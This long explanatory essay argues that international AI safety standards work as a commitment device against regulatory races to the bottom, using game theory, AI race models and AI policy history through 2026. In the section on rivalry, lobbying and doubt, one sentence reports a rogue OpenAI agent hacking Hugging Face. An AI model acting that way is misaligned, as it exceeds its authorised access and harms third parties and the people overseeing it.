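# International AI standards as a commitment device against a regulatory race to the bottom

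## What the argument says and the terms it uses

International AI safety standards are rules, common to several countries, on how developers build, test and release artificial intelligence systems. One argument for them is that competition discourages strict safety rules. Governments and companies may each want stricter rules than they adopt, because whoever acts alone loses business or strategic position to rivals. A rule that binds all of them reduces that loss, so they may jointly accept a rule that each would refuse alone. On this account, an international standard is a commitment device, an arrangement under which an actor loses something if it abandons a course it has chosen. The standard is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, in which competing jurisdictions or firms each lower their standards to avoid losing out to the others, and all end up worse off.

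The reasoning is older than AI, and its best-known illustration comes from ice hockey. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) discusses a 1969 *Newsweek* story about professional players who went without helmets even though a stick had just injured the brain of one player, Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Another player told the magazine that this was foolish, but that he didn't wear a helmet because the others didn't. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," he said, and nobody would mind. The story is often told with a secret ballot, which comes from a later account. A Taipei Times column (2005) on Schelling's book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978) reports that players who vote in secret almost always favour a rule requiring helmets.

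The same column explains how a player can vote for the helmet rule and still skate without a helmet. Without one, he may see and hear a little better or intimidate his opponents more, which raises his team's odds of winning at some risk to himself. Once the opponents take off their helmets too, the teams' odds return to what they were, but everyone bears the extra risk. Each player's own choice depends on what the others do, but a rule changes what they all do at once, so his standing against them stays the same.

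A government that rejects a strict AI law at home but calls for a strict international one may therefore be sincere, but it may also be hypocritical. It can support a rule without risk if nobody expects the rule to be adopted. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes major powers that all profess support for "responsible AI" while the contest for the lead keeps them from adopting concrete constraints. That pattern is consistent with both the argument and insincerity. The test is whether the government signs when it is offered a rule with real penalties.

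### The argument in four steps

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every actor gains if AI systems in general are safer, whoever makes them.
2. An actor that adopts strict rules alone loses position to its rivals. This loss is the competitive penalty.
3. A common rule, one minimum standard that applies to every party and takes effect only because it applies to every party, removes that penalty, since no rival may do what the actor has given up.
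4. An actor may therefore accept in common a rule that it would refuse alone.

The conclusion is qualified with "may" because some actors may still have no reason to sign a common rule. Safety rules impose direct burdens, such as months of testing before a release, and those burdens remain when everyone follows the rules. An actor that thinks the burden outweighs what it gains from general safety has no reason to sign. A common rule can also change actors' relative positions. For example, a requirement that slows everyone by six months may suit the leader better than the company six months behind.

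The gain from general safety depends on externalities, the effects of one actor's choice on others that the actor neither pays for nor gets paid for. When one country's AI rules cause such effects in other countries, they are usually called spillovers. Suppose a company releases a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at the time) and criminals use it to attack hospitals around the world. The company's home country collects most of the revenue but suffers only part of the harm. Its government would therefore tend to set rules too low for the world's good even if no business ever moved abroad, and the competitive penalty pushes them lower still. The hockey comparison is loose here, because a helmet protects its wearer while a safe AI system mostly protects other people.

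That difference makes free riders a bigger problem for AI than for hockey. A free rider benefits from the safety that others provide without contributing to it. In Schelling's example, once some shipowners have built a lighthouse, every passing ship has the light. Owners who share the cost still come out ahead if enough others join them, however much they resent the free riders, but if too few join, each pays more than the lighthouse is worth to them. To avoid that outcome, the parties to an agreement can set a participation threshold, the number or kind of members that must join before the agreement takes effect.

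American states ran an early race to the bottom over company law. In 1890 New Jersey offered businesses a permissive corporate charter with low fees, and Delaware copied the law to attract companies. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, warned of a similar race in the stringency of AI regulation, meaning how demanding the safety rules are. In his scenario, countries compete for the AI industry by offering incentives that speed up development, without increasing oversight to match. Protection can fall even if no country repeals a rule, because the rules may stay the same while AI systems grow more capable. Whether governments have behaved this way is a separate, empirical question.

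*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) defines the commitment device formally. In its simplest model, one firm builds a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. Each pays for its own safety work, and they share revenue that grows with the safety of the finished product. In the paper's worked case, with revenue split evenly and no regulation, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.5 and each firm earns 0.1875. If a regulator requires 0.5 units from the builder and 1 unit in the finished product, each firm earns 0.25 and the product is twice as safe.

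A private agreement on those levels would not hold, because the adapting firm moves last. Once the builder has put in its 0.5 units, the adapter can stop at 0.75 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The builder can foresee this, so it never makes that investment. The regulation benefits both firms because it removes the adapter's option to stop at 0.75. The case is a limited guide to international standards, because these firms are partners in one supply chain, while a race to the bottom needs rivals. The model also assumes an outside regulator, which states have to create for themselves.

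### Who can bind whom

A government can pass laws that bind the companies operating in its territory. A regulator, meaning an agency that applies such a law, can bind them only as far as the law allows. A company can use a contract to bind itself and any suppliers or customers who sign, but it has no authority over a rival. Governments likewise have no authority over one another, and no world government exists to bind them. An agreement among them therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer to keep it, given what the others will do.

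A company that wants a foreign competitor to face the same rules therefore has to go through two governments, its own and the competitor's. Trade law already works this way. Disputes under the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements are between governments, and the U.S. Department of Commerce tells American firms harmed by another member's breach to bring the problem to it.

People often use "standards" loosely, which obscures the fact that the instruments differ as much as the actors do. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes general agreement that standards matter for frontier AI safety, but adds that it is often unclear what people mean by the word.

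A technical standard is a document that specifies how to make, test or manage something. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write them by expert consensus. A standard is not binding by itself. Cihon calls standards "nominally voluntary" because other institutions can enforce them, and also points to past cases in which treaties, regulations and procurement contracts adopted them. A company then has to comply because the law or the contract requires it.

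A law binds the people and firms under a government's jurisdiction. Courts enforce it through penalties, and the legislature that passed it can usually repeal it. A treaty binds the states that consent to it. The preamble of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) describes free consent, good faith and the rule *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept) as universally recognised principles. A treaty usually binds companies only when governments write its terms into their own law.

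Standards, national laws and treaties can work together. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a treaty, distinguishes mandatory technical regulations from voluntary standards and, according to the WTO's *Technical barriers to trade*, strongly encourages members to base their measures on international standards. An international AI rule that binds in the sense the argument requires would probably have the same layers: a standard that defines safe practice, national laws that require companies to follow it, and a treaty that stops governments from quietly dropping those laws.

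### Two games with different needs

How much enforcement such a treaty needs depends on what each party would do if it were sure the others would comply. The two main possibilities have names in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices. In the tables below, two states, A and B, each choose between complying with a common AI safety rule and defecting from it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second B's.

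The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B complies, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by complying. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 0 by complying. A therefore defects either way, B does the same for the same reason, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3 by complying. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) states the dilemma as two inequalities: each party gets more by defecting, whatever the others do, and each gets more if all cooperate than if all defect.

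The assurance game, which some authors call the stag hunt or the trust dilemma:

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only the top two payoffs have changed places, so complying together is now worth more than cheating a partner who complies. A complies if it is sure B will too, but still defects if it expects B to defect, since 2 is better than 0. Mutual compliance and mutual defection are both stable, and the parties can get stuck in mutual defection, the worse outcome, through mistrust alone.

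Hockey could be either game. Many of the players in the *Newsweek* story believed that a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage. If they were right, a player without a helmet has an advantage over opponents who wear one, and the league must keep punishing offenders for as long as the rule exists. Others feared ridicule, which disappears once everybody wears a helmet. Schelling observes that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. If ridicule was the only problem, the league just needed to set a date for everyone to start wearing helmets.

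In the prisoner's dilemma, a state certain that its partner will comply still does better by cheating, so trust does not help and the payoffs have to change. A penalty of more than 1 for defecting makes complying the better choice when the other state complies, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game. A penalty of more than 2 makes complying better whatever the other state does. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, both thresholds double.

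The assurance game requires no penalty, but each party has to be confident enough that the other will comply. If the payoffs are read as amounts, A does better by complying whenever it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to comply. If the value of mutual compliance rises from 4 to 10, a likelihood of just over 22% is enough. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this point about verification, the means by which parties find out whether others are complying. They argue that the more the parties stand to lose from a race, the less perfect verification has to be. They also doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake. If they are right, and the game is in fact a prisoner's dilemma, a common rule on the most dangerous systems would fail.

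Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the payoffs in the first table to set out, and then reject, the view that states should race to build AI as capable as the best humans at everything. Katzke and Futerman hold that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is an assurance game, because even the winner risks war and loss of control. But a state may expect to gain a decisive lead, an advantage in AI so large that others could no longer punish it. If it also expects to control what it builds, racing alone looks like a gain that no later penalty can take back.

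Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show how both camps could be right under different conditions. In their model, two states each choose either to pause work on superintelligence or to race towards it at a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states consider the catastrophe mild compared with the value of winning, a race is the only stable outcome, especially if they are nearly level. As they come to fear catastrophe more, the game can become an assurance game, and with enough fear both find it rational to pause. Neither table captures another case in the model, in which the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and his co-authors think the room for a pause is limited but growing.

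Not every AI safety rule is an assurance game. A company that skips a month of testing on an ordinary product gains a month and probably destroys nothing, which looks much more like the prisoner's dilemma in the first table. Negotiators who are unsure which game they face would do better to plan for the prisoner's dilemma, because wrongly planning for it means paying for unnecessary inspections, while wrongly planning for an assurance game lets whoever cheats gain the advantage.

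The distinction also affects how far the past success of standards bodies is a guide to AI standards. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, separate standards that address a prisoner's dilemma, such as those on pollution, from standards that solve a coordination problem, where the parties mainly need to make matching choices. A manufacturer that ignores the common plug shape hurts its own sales, so the standard spreads with little enforcement. Developers have no such incentive to adopt safety standards for AI research, and Cihon, who favours these standards, concedes that existing market forces are too weak to make them do so.

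## How competition lowers AI rules, and how far it has

If the market will not make developers adopt safety standards, governments have to, but governments also compete with one another. A small model illustrates how this competition can affect their rules. Its numbers are invented, so only the relations between them are meaningful.

### Four governments and a penalty

Four identical governments each choose s, the stringency of their AI safety rules. Each one's payoff has three parts.

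- It gains b for every unit of stringency that any of the four adopts, including its own.
- It pays (c/2)s² for its own rules, so every extra unit costs more than the last.
- It loses k for every unit by which its own s exceeds the average of the other three. This is the competitive penalty. A government below the average gains at the same rate.

Let b be 2, c be 1 and k be 1. A government that tightens its rules slightly gets safety worth 2 per unit, bears a direct burden of s per unit and loses 1 per unit in position. Tightening is worthwhile as long as 2 is more than s + 1, so the government stops at s = 1, or (b − k)/c in general. All four governments do the same, so total stringency is 4. Each gets 8 in safety, bears a burden of 0.5 and ends up with 7.5.

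Without the penalty, each would go on to s = 2 and get 16 − 2 = 14. Competition therefore leaves every government 6.5 worse off, and none gains an advantage over the others, because all four sets of rules are equally strict.

A government that understands this still has no reason to raise its rules first. If it raises them to 2 while the other three stay at 1, it gets 10 in safety, bears a burden of 2 and loses 1 in position. That leaves it with 7, half a point less than before, while the others rise from 7.5 to about 9.8 each. Without the loss of position, it would have scored 8.

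Removing the penalty raises stringency only from 1 to 2, while the best level for all four governments together is 8. Each unit of stringency is worth 2 to each government, but a government deciding alone counts only its own 2 and neglects the spillovers to the other three. The penalty therefore accounts for one of the seven units between 1 and 8, and the neglected spillovers account for six. Other numbers would divide the gap differently.

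A race of this sort can be hard to see because competition can keep rules low without any government visibly cutting them. In the model, each government's best choice is 1 whatever the others do, so all four stay there. Governments also act on the penalty they expect, which may differ from the true one. If k is really 0 but officials believe it is 1, they still choose 1 and lose the same 6.5.

### When developers cut corners

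Published models of an AI race mostly deal with developers, and in them competition lowers safety under some conditions and has no effect on it under others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

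Suppose n teams are competing and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, no team cuts safety, even without a rule against it.

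So the teams race when shortcuts matter a lot compared with skill, when there are many teams, and when they dislike each other's success. Knowledge also increases the danger. The table uses the paper's formulas to give the probability of disaster when μ is 2.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teams, e = 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
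| Four teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the last column, the leader always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to full safety. A close race is therefore dangerous. The harm here comes from information about capability, so openness may not calm rivals as some hope, but inspectors who reported only on safety practices would not add to that harm. Extra teams are an exception to the rule that they raise the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. They then reduce the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

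*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race over many rounds. Simulated developers compete in pairs for a small benefit each round and a large prize at the finish, and they tend to copy whoever does better. Safe developers take precautions that reduce their earnings each round, and they advance at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and advance at a higher speed, v, but with probability p a setback wipes out what they have earned.

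If the finish is near, the prize outweighs everything else. A pair of unsafe developers collects it v times as fast as a safe pair but loses it to a setback with probability p, so developers as a group do better by being safe when p is above 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v). With v = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers face a dilemma because all would gain from safety, but imitation still leads them to drop it. Above 78%, fear of a setback is enough to make safe behaviour spread without regulation. Below 33%, developers do better by taking the risk, so a safety rule would leave them worse off. More competitors widen the range of the dilemma and eliminate the range in which fear is enough.

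By contrast, when the finish is far off, speed matters less and safe developers dominate. In some cases they are more cautious than is good for them. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such races and monitor less.

That conclusion needs care because "welfare" in their model means the developers' average payoff. In one version competitors share the harm from a setback, but the model has no bystanders. A developer may reasonably accept a 30% chance of losing its own investment, but the same reasoning doesn't extend to a 30% chance of an accident that shuts down other people's hospitals, which is the kind of risk international rules are meant to address. The warning about over-regulation applies more strongly to ordinary products. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, adds that blanket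 penalties reduce unsafe behaviour in the dilemma range but also suppress useful innovation in the low-risk range. Penalising only developers who had promised to be safe avoids most of that lost innovation.

### What governments said and what they changed

Models can show when governments would have a reason to lower their rules, but not whether they have done so. The clearest evidence that they have is officials naming a competitor when they lower a rule. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri collects many examples of what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

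Most of the politicians who have cited competition as a reason to regulate AI less are American. When President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, the White House described the order's requirements as a threat to American technological leadership. Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit the next month that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned that the country would lose the race to China without it.

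The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip the moratorium from the bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again on the ground that the United States was in a race. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal to override state laws by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Both later attempts were less sweeping than the moratorium, and none of the three became a statute.

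Abiri's argument about China is more tentative, since he has to infer motives from speeches and successive drafts. In July 2023 Chinese regulators published rules for generative AI that dropped two parts of an earlier draft: a blanket licensing requirement and an accuracy requirement that he considers unrealistic. They kept the content rules, algorithm filings and security assessments. Reuters called the result "far less onerous" than the draft, but the rules were new and gave Chinese companies more obligations than they had before. Xi Jinping had been urging officials to seize the high ground in AI since 2018, so the language of a race may have weakened regulation but did not prevent it.

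The European Union is the clearest case of a government retreating from rules it had already adopted. Its AI Act of 2024 puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start in August 2026. Weeks before that, the EU postponed them by sixteen months and delayed the duties for systems inside regulated products by a year.

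Officials gave two kinds of reason for the delay. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the legislators say that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected. They also say that the changes do not reduce the level of protection. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release of June 2026, puts more emphasis on competitiveness. In it, Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister for European affairs, calls the law a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". The release traces the whole simplification programme to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness.

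The administrative reason is real, and a government with no rivals might have waited too. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline shows that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards that companies need to show compliance, and the rest were still in development.

Late standards explain only part of the amendment. The EU also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide what counts as high-risk, and took machinery largely out of the Act's direct reach. It replaced companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning. Other changes made the Act stricter, including a new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act over-regulates, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*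 that the reform was "more cosmetic than real".

Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the amendment did not defer the duties on general-purpose AI models, the category that contains frontier AI. The European Commission began to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports, and providers of the most advanced models must now address risks such as loss of human control. If the EU had been trying to catch up at the frontier, it would have had most reason to relax these duties. But most of the companies they burden are American, while the postponed rules apply to a great many European firms, so the amendment looks more like relief for domestic business than a bid for the lead in AI. It still fits the four-government model, in which the penalty is a loss to one's own side.

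### Rules that spread upwards

The competitive penalty can also be negative, so that competition makes rules stricter. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). American law let California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country. Carmakers needed the Californian market, other states adopted California's limits, and in 1990 Congress moved the national standard towards them. A manufacturer that has already redesigned its cars has a reason to want the same rule elsewhere, since its competitors then have to pay as well. In the four-government model, this effect is a negative k. With k at −1, each government would choose 3, more than it would with no competition, and get 19.5.

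In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), a book on the EU's influence over rules elsewhere, the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that a jurisdiction can set rules for the world when five conditions hold. It must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict ones. It must also regulate something that cannot easily move elsewhere, and companies must prefer to make one version of their product for all markets.

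AI meets these conditions unevenly. The EU has a large market, and its rules apply to anyone who sells there, so a company can't avoid them by moving its head office. The EU's capacity to enforce those rules is more limited. The Commission can now demand access to frontier models, but its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Researchers, data centres and investment can also move elsewhere, even though customers stay.

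Whether the last condition holds depends on the rule. Developers train a frontier model once, at great expense, so safety tests on that model benefit users everywhere. A rule about features is easier to confine to one region. Meta, for instance, announced in 2024 that it would withhold its multimodal Llama models from the EU. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected some parts of the EU's regime to spread and others not to. Neither effect applies to a model that a foreign company or army trains and uses internally, because the stricter government has no sale to block.

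California has since regulated frontier AI, on its second attempt. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and exposed them to lawsuits. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of their use, and noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require a permit or prescribe any particular test.

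California has the most AI business to lose, yet it was the first state to pass a frontier safety law, though the gap between its two bills could be evidence of a race to the bottom. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought a stricter bill closer to California's law. The two states converged because New York loosened its bill, whereas Vogel described states converging by raising their standards to match a stricter state's.

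The direction has also changed in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three frontier AI proposals under consideration in early December 2026: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues note would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

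Sponsors risk little until their bill passes, and Congress has been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The administration's conduct is better evidence. It began 2025 by repealing safeguards in the name of the race, but by the end of 2026 it was reviewing models before their release.

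| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU bans on certain AI practices | In effect since February 2025; ban on AI-made sexual images added on 2 December 2026 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In effect since August 2025; enforcement began in August 2026 |
| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| EU rules for high-risk systems in products | Start on 2 August 2028 |
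| Federal statute overriding state AI laws | None |
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Before Congress; none is law |

### Older races to the bottom

AI policy has only a few years of history, but economists have looked for races to the bottom in other fields for decades and have found the strongest evidence in corporate tax. *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) covers 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999. When other countries cut their headline rates by one percentage point on average, a country tended to cut its own by about two-thirds of a point. The effect appeared only among countries that let capital move freely, as the theory predicts.

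Countries compete on labour standards mostly through enforcement. Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati, in *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (2013), compared 135 countries over 18 years. Standards in one country tended to fall when they fell elsewhere, and this pattern was stronger in how governments treated workers in practice than in the text of their laws. The size of the Commission's evaluation unit, which has 36 people, may therefore be a better indicator of where European AI policy is heading than the dates in the AI Act.

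Environmental rules offer the least support for a race to the bottom. David Konisky, in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), found that American states adjusted their enforcement to that of the states they competed with for investment, but did not consistently weaken it. Companies also seem to lose less from strict rules than they fear. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites, concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

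These studies mostly test whether one government reacts to another, and the four-government model contains no such reaction. Competition could therefore make rules too low everywhere without such a study detecting it. The results are more useful for showing when the penalty is large. A company can shift profits to a low-tax country on paper, whereas moving a factory to escape a pollution rule costs more than complying. Frontier AI is more like the factory, because a developer depends on data centres, electricity and a few thousand specialists. Avoiding the reporting duties in SB 53 would hardly justify a move. A rule that delayed each release by six months would carry a larger penalty, because the company would fall behind its competitors even if no company moved.

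### Rivalry, lobbying or doubt

Rivalry is one possible reason for a government to choose s = 1, as in the four-government model, where b is 2, c is 1 and k is 1. But a government would also choose exactly 1 without rivalry (k = 0) if officials doubted that the rules do much good (b = 1), or if lobbying doubled the political cost of regulating (c = 2). It may well talk about competition with China in all three cases.

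There is good reason to suspect that companies cite competition with China as a lobbying tactic. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI argued that state laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Fewer state rules would save both companies money on compliance even if China had no AI industry. Abiri recalls that Mark Zuckerberg, in his notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, planned to answer proposals to break up Facebook by saying that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. Abiri's own explanation for the Regulation Sacrifice is that it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. If he is right, much of his evidence shows that the race is a useful excuse, and shows less about how far it drives policy.

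Companies that ask for regulation may prefer a mild version. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

Doubts about the rules themselves also explain some of the opposition to them. Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it targeted the wrong thing, and Raposo considers the AI Act too demanding regardless of what other countries do. China adopting the same text would not resolve either objection.

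The explanations imply different behavior when circumstances change. A government held back only by rivalry should tighten its rules once its rivals are bound by them too, while one that doubts the rules should tighten them when it sees more danger, even if its rivals do nothing. The American turn toward regulation in 2026 fits doubt better, because the evidence of danger had changed while no treaty bound China and the contest with it continued. In July, according to Stan, a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

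Rivalry may still have held the response down. In the model, if b rises from 2 to 3 while the penalty k stays at 1, each government raises its strictness from 1 to 2, but without the penalty it would have gone to 3. So a change in the rules, stricter or weaker, does not prove how large the penalty is or whether it still exists. The cause of the European delay is also unclear, because late standards, business complaints and worry about competitiveness were all pressures to delay at the same time.

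An agreement on a common rule can relieve a minister's worry about foreign competition. But if the main obstacle is lobbying or doubts about the rule itself, the agreement has to overcome that obstacle at home before it can bind other countries.

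## Why a rule that binds everyone is easier to accept

A common rule relieves a government's worry about foreign competition. It also gives the government extra safety from abroad in return for every concession it makes at home, and in the four-government model this extra safety accounts for most of the gain.

### One rule for all four

With a safety benefit b of 2, a burden factor c of 1 and a competitive penalty k of 1, each government acting alone chooses s = 1 and gets a payoff of 7.5. Suppose the four governments consider a single rule that applies to all of them or to none. No government can be stricter or laxer than the rest, so the competitive penalty disappears. When a government accepts one more unit, the other three do too, so each extra unit brings it a safety benefit of nb = 8 instead of 2.

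With n governments, each one's payoff under a common rule of stringency s is therefore

nbs − (c/2)s²

which is highest at s = nb/c. For these four governments the best common rule is 8, and it gives each of them 32.

| Common rule | Safety gained | Burden | Payoff to each government |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (each chooses 1) | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| 8 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
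| 12 | 96 | 72 | 24 |
| 15 | 120 | 112.5 | 7.5 |

Every government prefers any common rule between 1 and 15 to the status quo, so negotiators can miss the best rule by a wide margin and still leave everyone better off.

The move to 8 is worth 24.5 to each government. Lower relative cost accounts for 6.5 of that, the amount each government was losing to the competitive penalty. The other 18 comes from induced safety, the stricter rules that each government gets from the others in exchange for its own. Most of the case for common AI rules therefore rests on induced safety rather than competition. If companies turn out to lose little from strict rules, as the studies of environmental regulation suggest, a common rule is still worth 18 to each government. But induced safety depends on spillovers, so it is large for rules on frontier models used worldwide and small for rules on how local hospitals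 schedule patients.

A government that stays at 1 because of doubts (b = 1) or lobbying (c = 2) would want a common rule of only 4, half of what the government held back by rivalry wants. The rule a government proposes for everyone may therefore be better evidence of its reasons than its domestic law is, provided it expects other governments to take the proposal seriously.

### A carbon price for the world

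Economists developed the theory of induced effort for climate change, and Martin Weitzman gave the fullest account in *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2017). He imagines an assembly that sets a global minimum price on carbon emissions by majority vote. Each nation votes on behalf of its citizens, with a vote weighted by population. Every country then charges at least that price by whatever means it likes, such as a tax or tradable permits. It keeps the revenue, so its real burden is the effort of emitting less.

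A nation that votes for a higher carbon price raises its own costs, but it also raises the price everywhere else, and the resulting emissions cuts abroad protect its own climate. Weitzman calls this incentive to vote for a higher price a "countervailing force" against self-interest. Separate national quotas create no such incentive. Each country wants its own quota to be as loose as possible, because a looser quota saves it money without changing anyone else's.

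The size of the force follows from a formula for a country's favourite world price. That price equals the damage that one more ton of emissions does to the country, multiplied by the ratio of the world's emissions cuts to the country's own cuts when the price rises. If a country would make one-hundredth of the world's cuts, each ton it cuts comes with 99 tons of cuts elsewhere, so it wants a price 100 times the damage it suffers from a ton. Weitzman proves that this price would also be best for the whole world if every country were like this one. Similarly, in the AI model, a government's favourite common rule, nb/c, would be best for the whole world if every government were identical to it.

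Real countries differ, so a majority vote need not produce the best price. The vote settles on the median preferred price, with half the population wanting a higher price and half a lower one, whereas the efficient price depends on the mean benefit. If countries respond about equally to a higher price, the vote comes close to the efficient price when the median benefit per person from an extra ton of cuts is near the mean. In the AI model, the vote can be far from the best rule if three of the governments have a b of 1 and the fourth, which fears AI accidents much more, has a b of 5. The mean is still 2, so the best common rule for the four together is still 8. But three of them want 4, and if their populations are equal they will outvote the fourth, which wants 20.

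Weitzman expects the price chosen by vote to be close to the efficient price. He cites a calculation by Matthew Kotchen in which a population-weighted vote yields $51 a ton, against an efficient price of $40, and considers the difference smaller than the error in the estimates. He is right, but estimates of the efficient price range from less than $10 to more than $100, so few results would have fallen outside that error.

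Weitzman also argues that one number is easier to negotiate than many. Part of this argument can be proved mathematically. If each voter has a favourite price and likes others less the further they are from it, no other price can beat the median favourite price in a majority vote. But when voters decide several numbers at once, every combination may lose to some other. There is no such proof for the broader claim that diplomats will find it easier to agree on one price than on n quotas, which Weitzman calls "a plausible behavioral conjecture".

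The talks that led to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol support the conjecture. According to Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, in *Symposium on International Climate Negotiations*, the negotiators considered more than ten formulas for sharing out emission cuts but could not agree on any. The chairman then let each industrialised country submit its own number. The European Union had offered a 15% cut as part of a common commitment, but lowered its offer to 8% when the common commitment failed. Australia and Iceland accepted increases of 8% and 10%. The US Senate voted 95 to 0 against the approach, partly for fear of free riders.

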